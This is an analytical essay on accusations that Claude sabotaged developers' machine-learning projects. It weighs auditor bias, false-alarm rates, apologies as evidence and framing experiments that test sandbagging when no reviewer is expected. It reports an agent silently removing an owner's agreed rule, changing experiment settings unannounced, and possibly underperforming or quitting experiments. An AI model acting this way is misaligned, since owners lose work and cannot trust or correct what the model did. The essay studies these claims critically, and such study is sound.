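
After Neon found the five faults in the sprite program, Astropulse had it audit his other projects. MadRobot reports that in a follow-up post he accused Claude of having "spiked every codebase it touched" and said that inference ran 1.6 times as fast without Claude's changes. Inference means running a finished model, so the figure concerns how long a user waits for a result, not the slow training run.

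"Spiked" implies that Claude did it on purpose. "Every" is also a strong word, and it seems to conflict with his remark that an earlier, smaller image model had none of the faults he found in the larger one. Perhaps Neon found different faults in the smaller model, or left that project out of the audit. MadRobot doesn't give the number of projects.

### The speed figure

At 1.6 times the speed, a job takes 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%, of the time it took before. A sprite that took eight seconds to draw would take five, so a rented graphics card would draw 720 sprites an hour instead of 450, which is a real saving for a small business.

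If Astropulse timed both versions properly, the figure shows that the code could be faster. If he also simply restored the code as it stood before Claude's edits, then those edits slowed it down. That would be a cleaner comparison than the two grids, because both versions come from the same project. But if Neon removed the edits, it may also have made other improvements, as agents often do when they clean up code. Some of the gain could then be Neon's own work, and it might have found a similar gain in code that Claude had never touched.

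The figure doesn't show why the code was slow. Programmers sometimes make a program slower for good reasons, such as saving memory, checking the output or improving the pictures. Suppose a model drew each sprite in 19 rounds of noise removal until Claude raised the number to 30. Going back to 19 would make drawing about 1.6 times faster, but it might make the sprites worse. Anyone with both versions could check whether it did by drawing the same sprites from the same seeds.

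The version history would help more than another audit. Astropulse could run the program as it stood after each of Claude's edits to see where it slowed down and what he had asked for at that point. An edit that Claude described as a speed improvement but that made the program much slower would deserve a close look, while forty edits that each slowed it by one percent would look more like clutter.

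### How the question affects the answer

Neon's verdict depends partly on what Astropulse asked it, but MadRobot reports the verdict without the prompt. Pearl likewise quotes Kozloski's complaint about his matchmaking software, in which he wrote that an examination of Claude's performance found it had "intentionally sabotaged our IQ estimation model", but doesn't give the question behind that finding. An auditor can see from the code that a rule is missing or a layer is frozen, but either a careless agent or a hostile one could have written the same line. The finding of intent therefore needs another basis, which may be the question the auditor was asked.

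Someone who asks "How did Claude sabotage this project?" has already assumed that Claude sabotaged it, so the auditor only has to supply details, and it will usually find some. A 20,000-line project with one minor fault per thousand lines contains 20 faults, whoever wrote it, and the auditor can list them all. Asking "Where does this program depart from the attached instructions?" would turn up many of the same faults without the accusation.

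In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues measured how much such wording matters. They gave eight models identical code and asked whether it had security flaws, changing only the text around it. In one comparison, the models had to either "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or "identify potential violations" of them. All eight found more real flaws when asked for violations, but they also wrongly flagged more safe code. Compared with asking a neutral question, asking for violations raised false alarms more than correct detections in seven of the eight. The gap was widest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about nine percentage points.

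Telling Gemini that the code had failed an earlier security check, rather than passed it, had a similar effect, raising its detections by about 8 points and its false alarms by about 16. A developer does something similar by telling Neon that other people have caught Claude sabotaging their work.

Naming the author also affected the results, though less for Gemini, which flagged slightly more code when the prompt attributed it to a new junior developer than to a senior security engineer. Shahriar and colleagues used short pieces of code and older models, and they didn't test naming a rival company's model as the author. Neon may well be less affected. Still, all eight models responded to the wording, and it would be surprising if the effect had disappeared completely.

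Leading questions can also hide faults. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) describes tests in which models looked for signs of poor design, such as overlong functions. Llama 3.1, an older open model, normally found about half of the overlong functions. With biased prompts it found almost none, and it did worst when told that the code had already passed an automated check. So Astropulse might have got a clean report on the same program if he had told Neon that all the tests had passed and asked it to confirm that the code was fine.

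### How often an AI auditor is right

A model can wrongly call correct code faulty even when the question is fair. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs did what a written description required, which is close to what Astropulse needed to know. They had a correct and a faulty version of each program. Depending on the prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 26% to 36% of the correct programs in one test set and 56% to 62% in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 23% to 34% in the first set and 35% to 40% in the second. On these two sets, both models accepted faulty programs much less often than they rejected correct ones.

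Asking for more detail often increased false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in the first set when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain the problem and write a fix. Audits normally require both. When Jin and Chen sorted the models' reasons for rejecting correct code, nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without a testable example, and another 14% relied on requirements that weren't in the description. The exercises were short and the models are now old, so the percentages don't carry over to Neon, but a persuasive explanation is clearly not enough to establish that a fault exists.

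In *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* (2026), the best model at detecting planted faults in machine-learning code reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.77. AUROC is the chance that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An auditor at 0.77 therefore ranks such a pair correctly about three times in four. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect auditor would score 1.0.

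An AUROC of 0.77 is well above chance, but it's a poor basis for accusing anyone. The number of false alarms depends on the score at which the auditor reports sabotage. If the scores of sabotaged and honest projects follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor with this AUROC can catch 70% of sabotaged projects while wrongly flagging 30% of honest ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 projects, using invented numbers of sabotaged projects.

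| Sabotaged projects in 1,000 | Sabotaged and flagged | Honest but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| 10 | 7 | 297 | 2% |
| 200 | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |

If sabotage is rare, nearly all the flagged projects are honest. A stricter threshold doesn't help much. The same auditor could flag only 10% of honest projects, but it would then catch only about 40% of the sabotaged ones. If 10 of 1,000 projects were sabotaged, it would flag 4 of them along with 99 honest ones.

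Astropulse's report that Neon flagged "every" project is stronger evidence than if Neon had flagged only some. Suppose he gave Neon five honest projects, and Neon had a 30% false-alarm rate with independent errors. Neon would have an 83% chance of flagging at least one project, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of flagging all five, so five flags would be strong evidence of a real problem. But the errors probably aren't independent, because the same auditor presumably answered much the same question each time, about code by the same agent for the same owner. If the question was leading enough to raise the false-alarm rate to 90%, Neon would flag all five honest projects 59% of the time.

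Neon may also report choices in Claude's programs as faults, even if they work, because it would have made different ones. Jin and Chen mention earlier research in which models acting as judges preferred outputs that resembled their own.

### What an apology is worth

Schirano also cited Claude's own reaction as evidence. In the post Pearl quotes, he wrote that "Claude will admit 'it was a mistake' but of course without explanations". Read literally, the admission does little to support his claim, since Anthropic also says that Claude makes mistakes. Schirano evidently took the missing explanation as evasion, but a model that didn't know what went wrong would respond the same way.

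Breunig argues that questioning a model doesn't prove anything, because it will almost always apologise when a user confronts it after a long, disappointing session, even if it made a good choice. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work, and predicts that it will still apologise. He attributes the habit to the laboratories' efforts to make models better at following instructions.

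Breunig is speaking from experience and doesn't count cases, but some research is consistent with the claim. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues, who found that models frequently abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it, and that the wording of the challenge matters. The paper's own results are more encouraging, because pushback can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer. Which effect is larger depends on how much the model may write before it answers. A model with room to reason can benefit even from a challenge that contains no information.

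A one-line apology is therefore less useful than a reply in which Claude goes back through the code and identifies the line that caused the trouble. Astropulse could change that line and run the program again. If the fault disappears, he has learned something about the code, whether or not Claude apologized.

Breunig does see some use in asking a model to explain itself. He describes how the developer Jesse Vincent responds to complaints about odd behaviour by asking whether anyone has asked the model why it did that. The model's answer often mentions something from hundreds of lines earlier in the context. In Astropulse's case, a passing remark about memory might have led Claude to freeze the caption layers. But Astropulse would still have to find that remark in the log, because a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what happened.

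Claude's statements in Anthropic's favour deserve the same caution. Breunig quotes the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of Claude built on the same underlying model. When researchers asked Mythos about its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, it endorsed the document overall. But in every response it also warned that the endorsement shouldn't count for much, since Claude had trained on it. A denial of sabotage would be no better as evidence than an admission. And if a user asks about old work in a new session, Claude may have only the code to go on, much like Neon.

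Astropulse could easily test Claude's apology for the sprite program by giving Claude a working program that someone else wrote, telling Claude that it sabotaged the program, and asking for an explanation. If Claude apologises for that too, its apology for the sprite program is not evidence of sabotage.

### A better audit

Astropulse's audit would be stronger evidence if Neon had also looked at projects that nobody suspected. Anthropic has run this kind of test on models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of the benign models. Someone tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

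The design is more useful here than the result. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so they were easier to catch than careful ones would be. The auditors also examined models, while Neon examined code, and Anthropic is a party to this dispute. But the test included two benign models, so the auditors could also be tested on whether they would accuse an innocent model. Astropulse's audit had no equivalent, as far as MadRobot describes it.

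Someone could collect 20 versions of the sprite program, all written to the same brief: five from Claude, five from Neon, five from another agent and five from human programmers. Before the audit, they would remove the authors' names, including from comments and the edit history, where coding agents often leave them. Neon might still recognise its own style, so it would be sensible to add a second auditor from another company.

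The question should be neutral and the same for all 20. Shahriar and colleagues used "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable" as their neutral version. Here the auditor could list every departure from the brief, including harmless and helpful ones, and predict how each affects speed or picture quality. It shouldn't guess at motives.

Jin and Chen propose testing a model's suggested fix by running the original and corrected programs and comparing the results. Testing a claim about speed means making one fix at a time, timing the program and checking that the pictures haven't changed. Testing a claim about frozen layers means comparing two checkpoints. A finding that makes no difference when tested is removed from the list.

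If four of Claude's five programs had serious confirmed faults, and so did four of the five by human programmers, the audit would give no reason to single out Claude. If all five of Claude's had them and only one of the other 15 did, Claude would have a problem with this kind of work that the other authors mostly didn't share. Six faulty programs picked at random from the 20 would include all five of Claude's only about once in 2,600 tries. The next step would be to repeat the exercise with equally difficult programs unrelated to machine learning, to tell whether Claude was holding back or just bad at the job.

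## What other developers reported and how they explained it

As of 28 November, nobody had published an independent investigation that others could check, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German account of the dispute. Astropulse's supporters pointed instead to complaints from other developers, which made his experience look less like bad luck on one project. Some of those complaints resemble his, but others are about something else.

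### The complaints

Schirano's complaint came first and is the broadest. He wrote that Claude models used for research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". Pearl explains that he meant machine-learning research. The passages that Pearl, MadRobot and Faisal quote don't include an example from any stage.

Schirano offered a workaround, a skill called "DoNotSabotage". A skill is a set of written instructions that a coding agent loads when needed, and this one sends Claude's work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or to Neon. Schirano was evidently frustrated, but the skill doesn't show that Astra or Neon did any better on the same tasks. Arbus replied to him the next day, and Pearl reports that the two then continued their exchange in private. If Schirano gave Anthropic any examples, they aren't public.

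Yacine Mahdid complained that Claude changed configurations, the settings for an experiment such as batch size and learning rate, during attempts to reproduce research papers. A reproduction has to use the original settings, so even a change that would be helpful in most programming can spoil it. Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy with a batch size of 256. If the agent halves the batch size to save memory without telling the researcher, and gets 76%, the researcher may conclude that the paper is wrong.

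An agent may change a configuration for innocent reasons. Papers often leave settings out, so the agent has to guess, and many describe experiments on larger machines than the reader has. These changes are unusually easy to check when the paper gives its settings, because anyone can compare those settings with the agent's file line by line.

Kozloski's complaint is the most detailed. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" in the model that Keeper, his matchmaking company, uses to predict attraction, and had sabotaged the company's model for estimating IQ. He then posted a dated account of events, which he offered as proof. As Pearl reads the account, Claude seemed to agree to add the policy on race, then removed it without saying so.

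By Kozloski's figure, the change affected about 6.5% of members with written look preferences, so it could easily have gone unnoticed. At that rate, a random check of ten profiles would miss the problem about half the time.

He concedes that Claude left traces of what it did. That counts against concealment, since an agent trying to hide a change would have good reason to clear them away. But the traces don't help an owner who has no reason to look for them, and an agent that agrees to a rule should tell the owner when it removes that rule.

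If his account is accurate, it comes closer to sabotage than anything on Astropulse's list. An agent might freeze some layers because it is short of memory, but to disregard skin tone, Claude would have had to decide that the preference shouldn't count. The likely motive, however, is an objection to what the software did, which has little to do with holding back machine-learning research. An agent with the same objection might have done the same in a program that involved no machine learning.

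Many people shared the objection. X user @coldhealing summed up the complaint as "Claude is preventing me from vibecoding a race and iq based dating app". (Vibecoding means building software by telling an AI what you want, without reading much of the code.) That's a fair criticism of the product, but it doesn't settle whether Claude behaved well. Someone who thinks Claude should have refused to work on the app can still think it should have told Kozloski it was refusing.

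Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of the games company Epic Games, also seemed at first to back Astropulse. Faisal reports that he replied to the post, called the behaviour "terrible" and said it had interrupted his research in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics. Sweeney later clarified that he was criticising Anthropic's anti-distillation feature, which is meant to stop customers from training other models on Claude's answers. His reply therefore doesn't confirm that Claude writes bad training code.

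Faisal's summary of the other complaints has the same problem. According to the summary, developers accused Claude of scrambling data, running the wrong code and refusing jobs that other models accept. Scrambling data or running the wrong code could be sabotage or error, but refusing a job is neither.

### How far the reports support one another

Several people finding the same fault independently would be much stronger evidence than one person finding it. Suppose a complaint like this is twice as likely to appear if Claude has a special problem with machine learning as it is if Claude doesn't. Three independent complaints would then multiply the odds of a special problem by eight. If the second and third appeared mainly because the first was popular, all three together might do little more than double the odds.

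Astropulse ran his test because he had read Schirano's post, so the two reports aren't independent. He may also have taken his choice of rival model, Neon, from that post, since Neon is one of the two models that Schirano's skill sends work to. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), a preliminary study prompted by the dispute, describes Astropulse's post as a reported replication of Schirano's claim. Many readers also took it that way, but a replication repeats a specified procedure, and Schirano's post specified little beyond using Claude for research and seeing whether it went badly.

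Kozloski posted his accusation on 27 November, when both of the earlier posts were already circulating. The events at Keeper may have begun well before that, and the publicity didn't cause them. But it may have influenced his decision to look for a problem, and it gave him a word for the missing rule he found, which a developer in October would probably have called a bug.

In the Reddit thread about Schirano's complaint, Pearl found many users who said the same thing had happened to them. These reports don't show how often Claude fails, because nobody knows how many projects there were. A hundred users could report the problem whether Claude fails in one project out of five or one out of five hundred. Nobody collected reports from people whose projects went well, and those people had little reason to post.

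The cases are also too different to treat as combined evidence. Astropulse got a slow program and poor sprites, Mahdid found altered settings, and Kozloski had a rule that Claude apparently disapproved of. A single hidden policy against AI research would be an odd explanation for all three, particularly the last.

In all of these reports, an agent changed something, or left out something its owner had asked for, and the owner found out later. That similarity deserves some weight because people who are merely joining in with a popular complaint tend to repeat it in general terms, while Mahdid and Kozloski each described particular changes in their own line of work. Breunig described the same experience without accusing Anthropic of anything. Together, the reports make it quite likely that Claude changes things without telling people. They are much weaker evidence on whether it does so on purpose,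 or more often than other agents.

### Breunig's explanation

*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* lists four possible explanations for the reports. The tasks may just be hard, Claude may be more cautious in certain contexts, Anthropic's safeguards on AI research may contribute, or Claude may be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Breunig suggests a fifth explanation, that the laboratories have trained their agents to take the initiative.

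Breunig argues that laboratories build agents that make assumptions and carry on because users get annoyed when an agent keeps stopping to check with them. When the instructions don't cover something, the agent follows the existing code or whatever was common in its training data. It makes many such choices in a long task. The agent looks clever if the owner happens to agree with them, but if not, he writes, "it looks like ineptitude at best, sabotage at worst".

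He came to this view after moving from building websites to running novel experiments with decision models. A short prompt is often enough for a website, because the usual way of doing things is also what most people want. In the experiments, he found Claude frustrating to work with. It would treat an offhand remark, or a question he meant to file for later, as an instruction. On the next run it would silently change many variables at once, and he would have to find the changes and rerun the experiment.

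This ruins experiments. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to try a new style of caption, and the new captions on their own would raise a model's score by three points. If the agent also changes the learning rate, and that lowers the score by five points, the score drops by two and the researcher throws out a good idea. The code contains no bug, and each change might have been sensible by itself.

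To fix the problem, Breunig wrote a skill that told Claude to base its hypotheses on observations, run experiments that could prove or disprove them, and change only the thing it was testing. He says this "largely fixed the silent editing issues". He thinks people who use ready-made systems for automated research tend not to run into the problem because the prompts in those systems already contain similar rules.

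He reports similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT models, the Chinese GLM models, and "abliterated" models, whose guardrails somebody has removed. His experience with abliterated models shows that the same unannounced changes can occur without guardrails. But abliterating a model requires its internal numbers, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's, so he can't have tested this on Claude, where guardrails might still contribute to the changes.

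The success of the written rules is better evidence against sabotage, at least in his own project. A page of advice on scientific method probably wouldn't have stopped Claude if it had been trying to spoil his experiments, but it would have given Claude better guidance if it had been guessing at what he wanted.

Still, this is one developer's experience, and he says he can't speak to what happened to the others. He doesn't count how often each model made unannounced changes, so "similar" could mean that GPT does it half as often as Claude or twice as often. He also didn't publish runs with and without the skill, and he may have become better at giving instructions while he was writing it.

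Breunig adds that the laboratories have a hard time noticing the problem because their engineers help decide what a model does by default. When those engineers give a vague instruction, the model usually fills in the details the way they want. An outsider doing something unusual has to spell out everything that differs from the default. This would help explain how Anthropic's staff could honestly find Claude excellent for research while some customers find it maddening.

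### How well it fits Astropulse's case

Breunig would expect trouble in work like training a pixel-art model, because an agent could fill gaps in its instructions with habits from photographic models. Those habits could damage the sprites even though they look like good practice.

The shortage of high-resolution pictures fits the explanation well if Astropulse hadn't specified the proportions of each image size. The agent would otherwise have to choose them itself, and it may choose a mix based more on the graphics card's limits than on the artist's needs.

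**The documentation that didn't match the code** probably fits Breunig's explanation too. He doesn't discuss documentation, but an agent that makes many unannounced changes can easily leave it out of date.

Breunig's account fits the frozen text conditioning less well. Initiative explains what an agent does where it has no instructions, but Astropulse had told Claude not to freeze the text conditioning. The account can cover this only if Claude took a later passing remark as an order, and no such remark has come to light.

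The missing cache fits these explanations least well. Astropulse says he asked for a cache and didn't get one, so Claude did too little. The request wasn't unusual either, since storing embeddings is a routine step in training image models that Claude should have seen many times. Haste or a botched edit would explain the omission better than too much initiative.

**The repeated accumulation work** has two possible explanations. Claude may have picked the number of groups itself and Neon misread the setting, in which case it was an ordinary choice that Astropulse hadn't expected. Or the program may really have done the same work four to six times over, which would be bad code and wouldn't require a theory about initiative to explain.

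Astropulse's other projects are harder to judge. KIberblick reports that Neon's audit found "active decisions" to slow his tools down. Neon could have used that phrase for any deliberate choice that made a tool slower, and an agent with a lot of initiative will make many such choices. It should also make some choices that speed the tools up, but the audit's reported findings include only the harmful ones.

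The larger gap in the explanation is that Astropulse complained about a difference between Claude and Neon, while Breunig describes a tendency that several companies' models share. He doesn't mention Gemini. If Neon is just as prone to making its own choices, that tendency can't fully explain why its program produced better sprites. Perhaps its choices happened to suit pixel art, or Astropulse gave it fuller instructions. Or Claude may have the tendency more strongly than Neon does, which would be a defect in Claude even if nobody intended it.

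Breunig extends his argument to complaints about privacy, copyright and regulation, where he expects Claude to fall back on its training. Kozloski's case looks similar, but initiative would explain only why Claude acted on its own view of skin-tone preferences. It's a poor excuse for agreeing to the owner's rule and then removing it without saying so.

### How people took the grids

The post spread well beyond people who train image models. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* puts its audience at 1.2 million views. The Hacker News thread about it had the title "Claude sabotaging ML research tasks?", with a question mark that Astropulse's own post did without. (His words, in capitals, were "ITS VERY VERY REAL WTF".)

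People who believed him had sensible reasons. He had doubted the claim and changed his mind after trying it, he had trained image models before, and he showed a result anyone could look at. Some had also seen excerpts from a system card in which Anthropic described limits that users wouldn't be able to see. The excerpts came from June and described a policy Anthropic had since withdrawn, but a reader who saw them next to the grids could easily think they described the current model. Faisal reports that BeffJezos, a prominent account on X, helped spread the claim.

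One reply to Astropulse called the behaviour "worse than saying no". After a refusal, the developer loses a few minutes and takes the work to another model. But if Claude accepts the job and does it badly, the developer pays for the training run and may then spend days looking for the fault in the pictures or captions. At worst, nobody finds the fault and the developer draws a false conclusion from the result.

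Developers had made the same argument in June about the hidden limits. In the Hacker News thread *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* (rarisma, 2026), the commenter Avicebron wrote, "Fail cleanly. Anything else makes it too difficult to rely on." Another, mapontosevenths, answered that "Doing a worse job IS an error" and that software should treat it as one. They were writing months before Astropulse's post, but their point applies to that case too. An owner who loses two days to a silent change loses them whether or not the agent meant harm.

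The doubters also had some evidence. KIberblick reports that commenters on Hacker News found Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, equally prone to clumsy decisions outside well-documented territory. These commenters use both products, and their view agrees with Breunig's. But like the accusers, they were relying on memory and hadn't run the two agents side by side on the same tasks. Someone who thinks both agents are clumsy may overlook a difference between them.

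Other doubters wanted to see full logs before they took a side. Breunig described the evidence in circulation as "screenshots or hearsay" and wanted experiments that other people could repeat. The request was reasonable, given how serious the accusation was. Unlike the grids, a log would show, for example, whether Claude mentioned the frozen layers at the time and Astropulse missed it.

A developer might keep a log private even if it supports his claim, because it may contain his code, captions, server passwords and months of unguarded remarks. Astropulse sells access to his models, and Kozloski's records could include information about Keeper's members. Either could publish a log with the private parts removed, but a sceptic might wonder what else was missing. It would persuade more people if Claude made the same mistakes in a small new project that contained no secrets. Faisal says some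 developers tried to reproduce the behaviour, but he doesn't report what they found.

### The charge of hindering competitors

Many people who believed the reports also attributed a motive to Anthropic. Pearl describes a broad feeling in the Reddit thread that the company was acting anticompetitively, and quotes a user called Singular23, who blamed something "engineered into the models".

People had this suspicion before Schirano's post. When Anthropic hid some of its limits in June, critics called the decision monopolistic. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an essay on the same episode, says that people throughout the AI community outside Anthropic were outraged, in part because the company was withholding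 the latest capabilities specifically from AI research. But the essay adds that the stated target was narrower than AI research as a whole.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing down other laboratories. It says it limits some of Claude's research skills because it worries about how fast AI is developing, but whatever the reason, Anthropic benefits when a rival gets less help from Claude. When people say the safety argument is only a cover for business, Breunig responds, "Why not both?" That seems to me to describe the incentives correctly, but incentives alone can't show that the company did anything in secret.

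The charge also fits poorly with the two most detailed complaints. Claude doesn't generate images, so Retro Diffusion takes no customers from Anthropic, and neither does a matchmaking company. Anthropic wouldn't hold back a competitor by ruining a set of sprites. It would lose a paying customer, and in Schirano's and Astropulse's cases the work went to its actual competitors, OpenAI or Google.

Nobody has produced evidence of a hidden measure against rival laboratories, but a defender of the charge could argue that Anthropic has one and that it accidentally harmed small firms because it affected anyone whose code trained a model. Such a mistake is plausible because Anthropic's visible safeguards make similar ones. Its documentation describes a category of refusal for requests that might help to develop competing AI models, and KIberblick notes that, by Anthropic's own account, harmless machine-learning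 work can trigger it. In those cases, however, the customer gets a refusal message. The charge could explain Astropulse's sprites only if a second measure made the same kind of mistake without telling the customer.

Faisal also mentions that Anthropic's shares, which began trading in New York on 19 November at $83, fell below that price on the day Schirano's post went viral. The timing is not enough to conclude that the post caused the fall, but a newly listed company with many business customers would suffer badly if one of them proved that it had been spoiling their work.

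If Claude holds back to protect Anthropic's business, it should do worse work when it believes the code will help a competitor than when it believes the same code is for a student's homework. A tester could check this without judging anyone's motives by keeping the task, model and files identical, changing only the sentence about who the code is for, and comparing the results over many runs.

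## Measured tests of Claude on AI research

Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran a test much like this within days of the posts. His write-up, *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, describes three groups of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Du gave Claude only the task. In the second, he added that its code would become training data for a new model. In the third, he also said that no human would review the code. If Claude holds back when its work might help another model and nobody is watching, it should do worst in the third group.

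The main task came from KernelBench, a set of exercises in writing kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics chip. PyTorch already has good kernels for common operations, so programmers often beat its speed by combining several operations into one kernel. Suppose part of a model doubles 100 million numbers, adds one to each and then sets the negative ones to zero. Three separate kernels each read and write the whole list, moving 2.4 gigabytes in total. One combined kernel reads and writes it once, moving 0.8 gigabytes, and may take only a third as long.

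A kernel passed only if it compiled, gave the right answers on new random inputs and ran faster than PyTorch's version. Zafar (2026) points out in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* that Claude's statements about its own work didn't affect the score. This makes the experiment better evidence than an audit or an apology.

In the first run, which used eight model designs, 92% of kernels passed when Claude got the plain task and 69% passed when it got the full wording. Du reported this as a 25% drop, relative to the plain-task rate. Sessions with the full wording also took 42% longer.

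### The 20-minute limit

Huxiu reports that Du had overlooked the test's 1,200-second limit on each session, which other researchers soon pointed out. According to KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), 39% of the sessions with the full wording hit this limit, compared with 5% of the plain ones.

With a time limit like that, Claude can fail because it works slowly, even if its work is good. If a kernel normally takes Claude 15 minutes, 42% more time brings it to 21.3 minutes, and the test stops Claude just over a minute before it finishes. The share of sessions that hit the limit differed by 34 percentage points, more than the 23-point difference in the pass rate, so the limit could in principle explain the whole drop in passes.

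Claude had sometimes saved a good kernel before a session ran out of time. KIberblick reports that five of the seven kernels saved in stopped sessions passed. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found something similar with other coding tasks and mostly older models, where 22 of 81 runs that hit a time limit had already produced a working fix. A tester therefore needs to record whether a session ran out of time separately from whether its code works.

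Du then tried 36 other designs, and the drop shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant. A Japanese summary, らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), quotes him as saying he used "the same design" again, so the wider choice of tasks probably did more to shrink the gap than any change to the time limit. By early December the study had grown to 855 sessions. Zafar reports that with a 60-minute limit, roughly nine in ten kernels passed, regardless of what Du had told Claude. This result addresses the critics' objection more directly than the 36-design rerun.

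### What "not significant" leaves open

The 95% confidence interval for the 7% drop ran from 25% worse to 11% better. If 90 of 100 kernels pass with the plain task, a 7% drop means about 84 pass with the full wording, but the interval covers from about 68 to all 100.

"Not significant" means that chance could easily have produced a gap of this size even if the wording made no difference, but the wording may still have had an effect. The interval only just includes the 25% drop from the first run, so the rerun on its own weakened the first result without disproving it.

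KIberblick also reports that, in the rerun, Claude did worse when Du mentioned only the new model than when he also said that nobody would review the code. This makes chance a more likely explanation, because a model that held back when it thought it wouldn't be caught should have done worse when told there would be no review.

The 60-minute result is harder to explain away, but the scoring treats a kernel that beats PyTorch by 1% the same as one that runs twice as fast. So Claude could write slightly slower kernels under one wording without changing the pass rate, and Du would have to compare the speeds to find out.

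The evidence for extra effort has held up better than the evidence for a drop in quality. Even with the longer limit, sessions in which Claude expected no review took 25% more time and 22% more turns. Huxiu reports that Claude also wrote about a quarter more code. Du argued that this doesn't look like sandbagging, because Claude did more work. That's a good argument against laziness, but the high pass rate is a better argument against sabotage, since a saboteur can work hard and one of Astropulse's complaints was that Claude's program did too much work.

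For the larger study, Du added a fourth wording, in which Claude's code would still train a new model but a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name. Zafar reports that these sessions were, if anything, slightly shorter than the plain ones. Claude took longer when it expected no reviewer, but apparently not just because it was helping to build another model. It may check its own work more carefully when nobody else will, a possibility Du also raises.

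KIberblick quoted a commenter who asked whether Claude would also take longer on a task unrelated to AI if told that nobody would check the result. If it did, the extra time would have nothing to do with rival models.

### From kernels to sprites

Kernel writing is a poor stand-in for Astropulse's project, because a small sprite model can use PyTorch's own kernels. Du's other task was closer: he planted a bug in nanoGPT, a small public program for training language models, and asked Claude to find and fix it. The test ran the repaired program for 2,500 training steps and measured the resulting model's error on text it hadn't trained on. A repair passed if the lowest error fell between 1.361 and 1.511, the range for the program without the bug.

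Claude passed in all 162 sessions. If it failed at 2% of such repairs, it would pass 162 in a row only about 4% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with Schirano's claim that Claude tries to sabotage research at every stage.

Both of Du's tasks are machine-learning work under every wording, so a Claude that spoiled all such work would do equally badly in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The experiment's only evidence against that possibility is its high overall scores, including the perfect score.

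But the repair was easy, typically taking Claude about a minute and a half in the sessions Du first reported, while Astropulse wanted a whole training program. The check would also have missed several of the faults on Astropulse's list, such as the missing cache and the wrong documentation. Du asked Claude to find a bug, whereas Astropulse complained that Claude had ignored instructions.

Du tested Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2, the model whose AI research skills Anthropic openly limited in training. KIberblick adds that in the first kernel run, the checking script contained comments about the study's purpose. Claude may have read them and behaved better than usual. Every group had the same comments, so the comments alone can't explain the first gap, but they could have affected how Claude reacted to the different wordings.

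METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides the closest evidence on the complaint about slow code. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gave people eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which Astropulse may also have been doing. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight.

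So a recent Claude model can speed up training code considerably when someone asks for that and stays involved. The pilot didn't include another company's model, so it can't show whether Neon would have done better. Its participants also watched the running time throughout, whereas an owner who hands over a whole project may not notice for days that the code is slow.

### The experiments Mythos 5.2 didn't run

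Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, according to Anthropic's system card.

The percentage of tests that the model quit doesn't show whether it told the user or invented a result. Quitting and telling the user is no more sabotage than openly refusing, but inventing a result is a false report, which is far more serious. Interpreting the percentage also requires knowing how often other models quit the same tests and whether the experiments were possible with the tools the model had.

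Most customers can't use Mythos, but the figure may also apply to Fable 5.2, which they can use and which shares the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says the safeguards are the only difference. If the underlying model tends to give up early, Fable 5.2 probably does too, though how often it quits in practice will also depend on a customer's tools and instructions. The figure is only weak evidence about Opus 5.5.

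The difficulty of training code is probably not why Mythos quits. METR (2026) judged an early version substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well in a speed test based on nanoGPT. Anthropic supplied some of the information behind that judgement and could review and edit the summary, so the judgement isn't fully independent. The released model may behave differently from the early version.

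The 63% figure has little bearing on the sprites, because Claude finished Astropulse's program and it ran for 24,000 steps. At most, an agent that tends to skip experiments might also skip the short trial that would have exposed a frozen layer.

### A fair rerun of the sprite comparison

None of these tests involved training an image model or compared Claude with Neon on the same research task. A rerun of Astropulse's comparison could do both.

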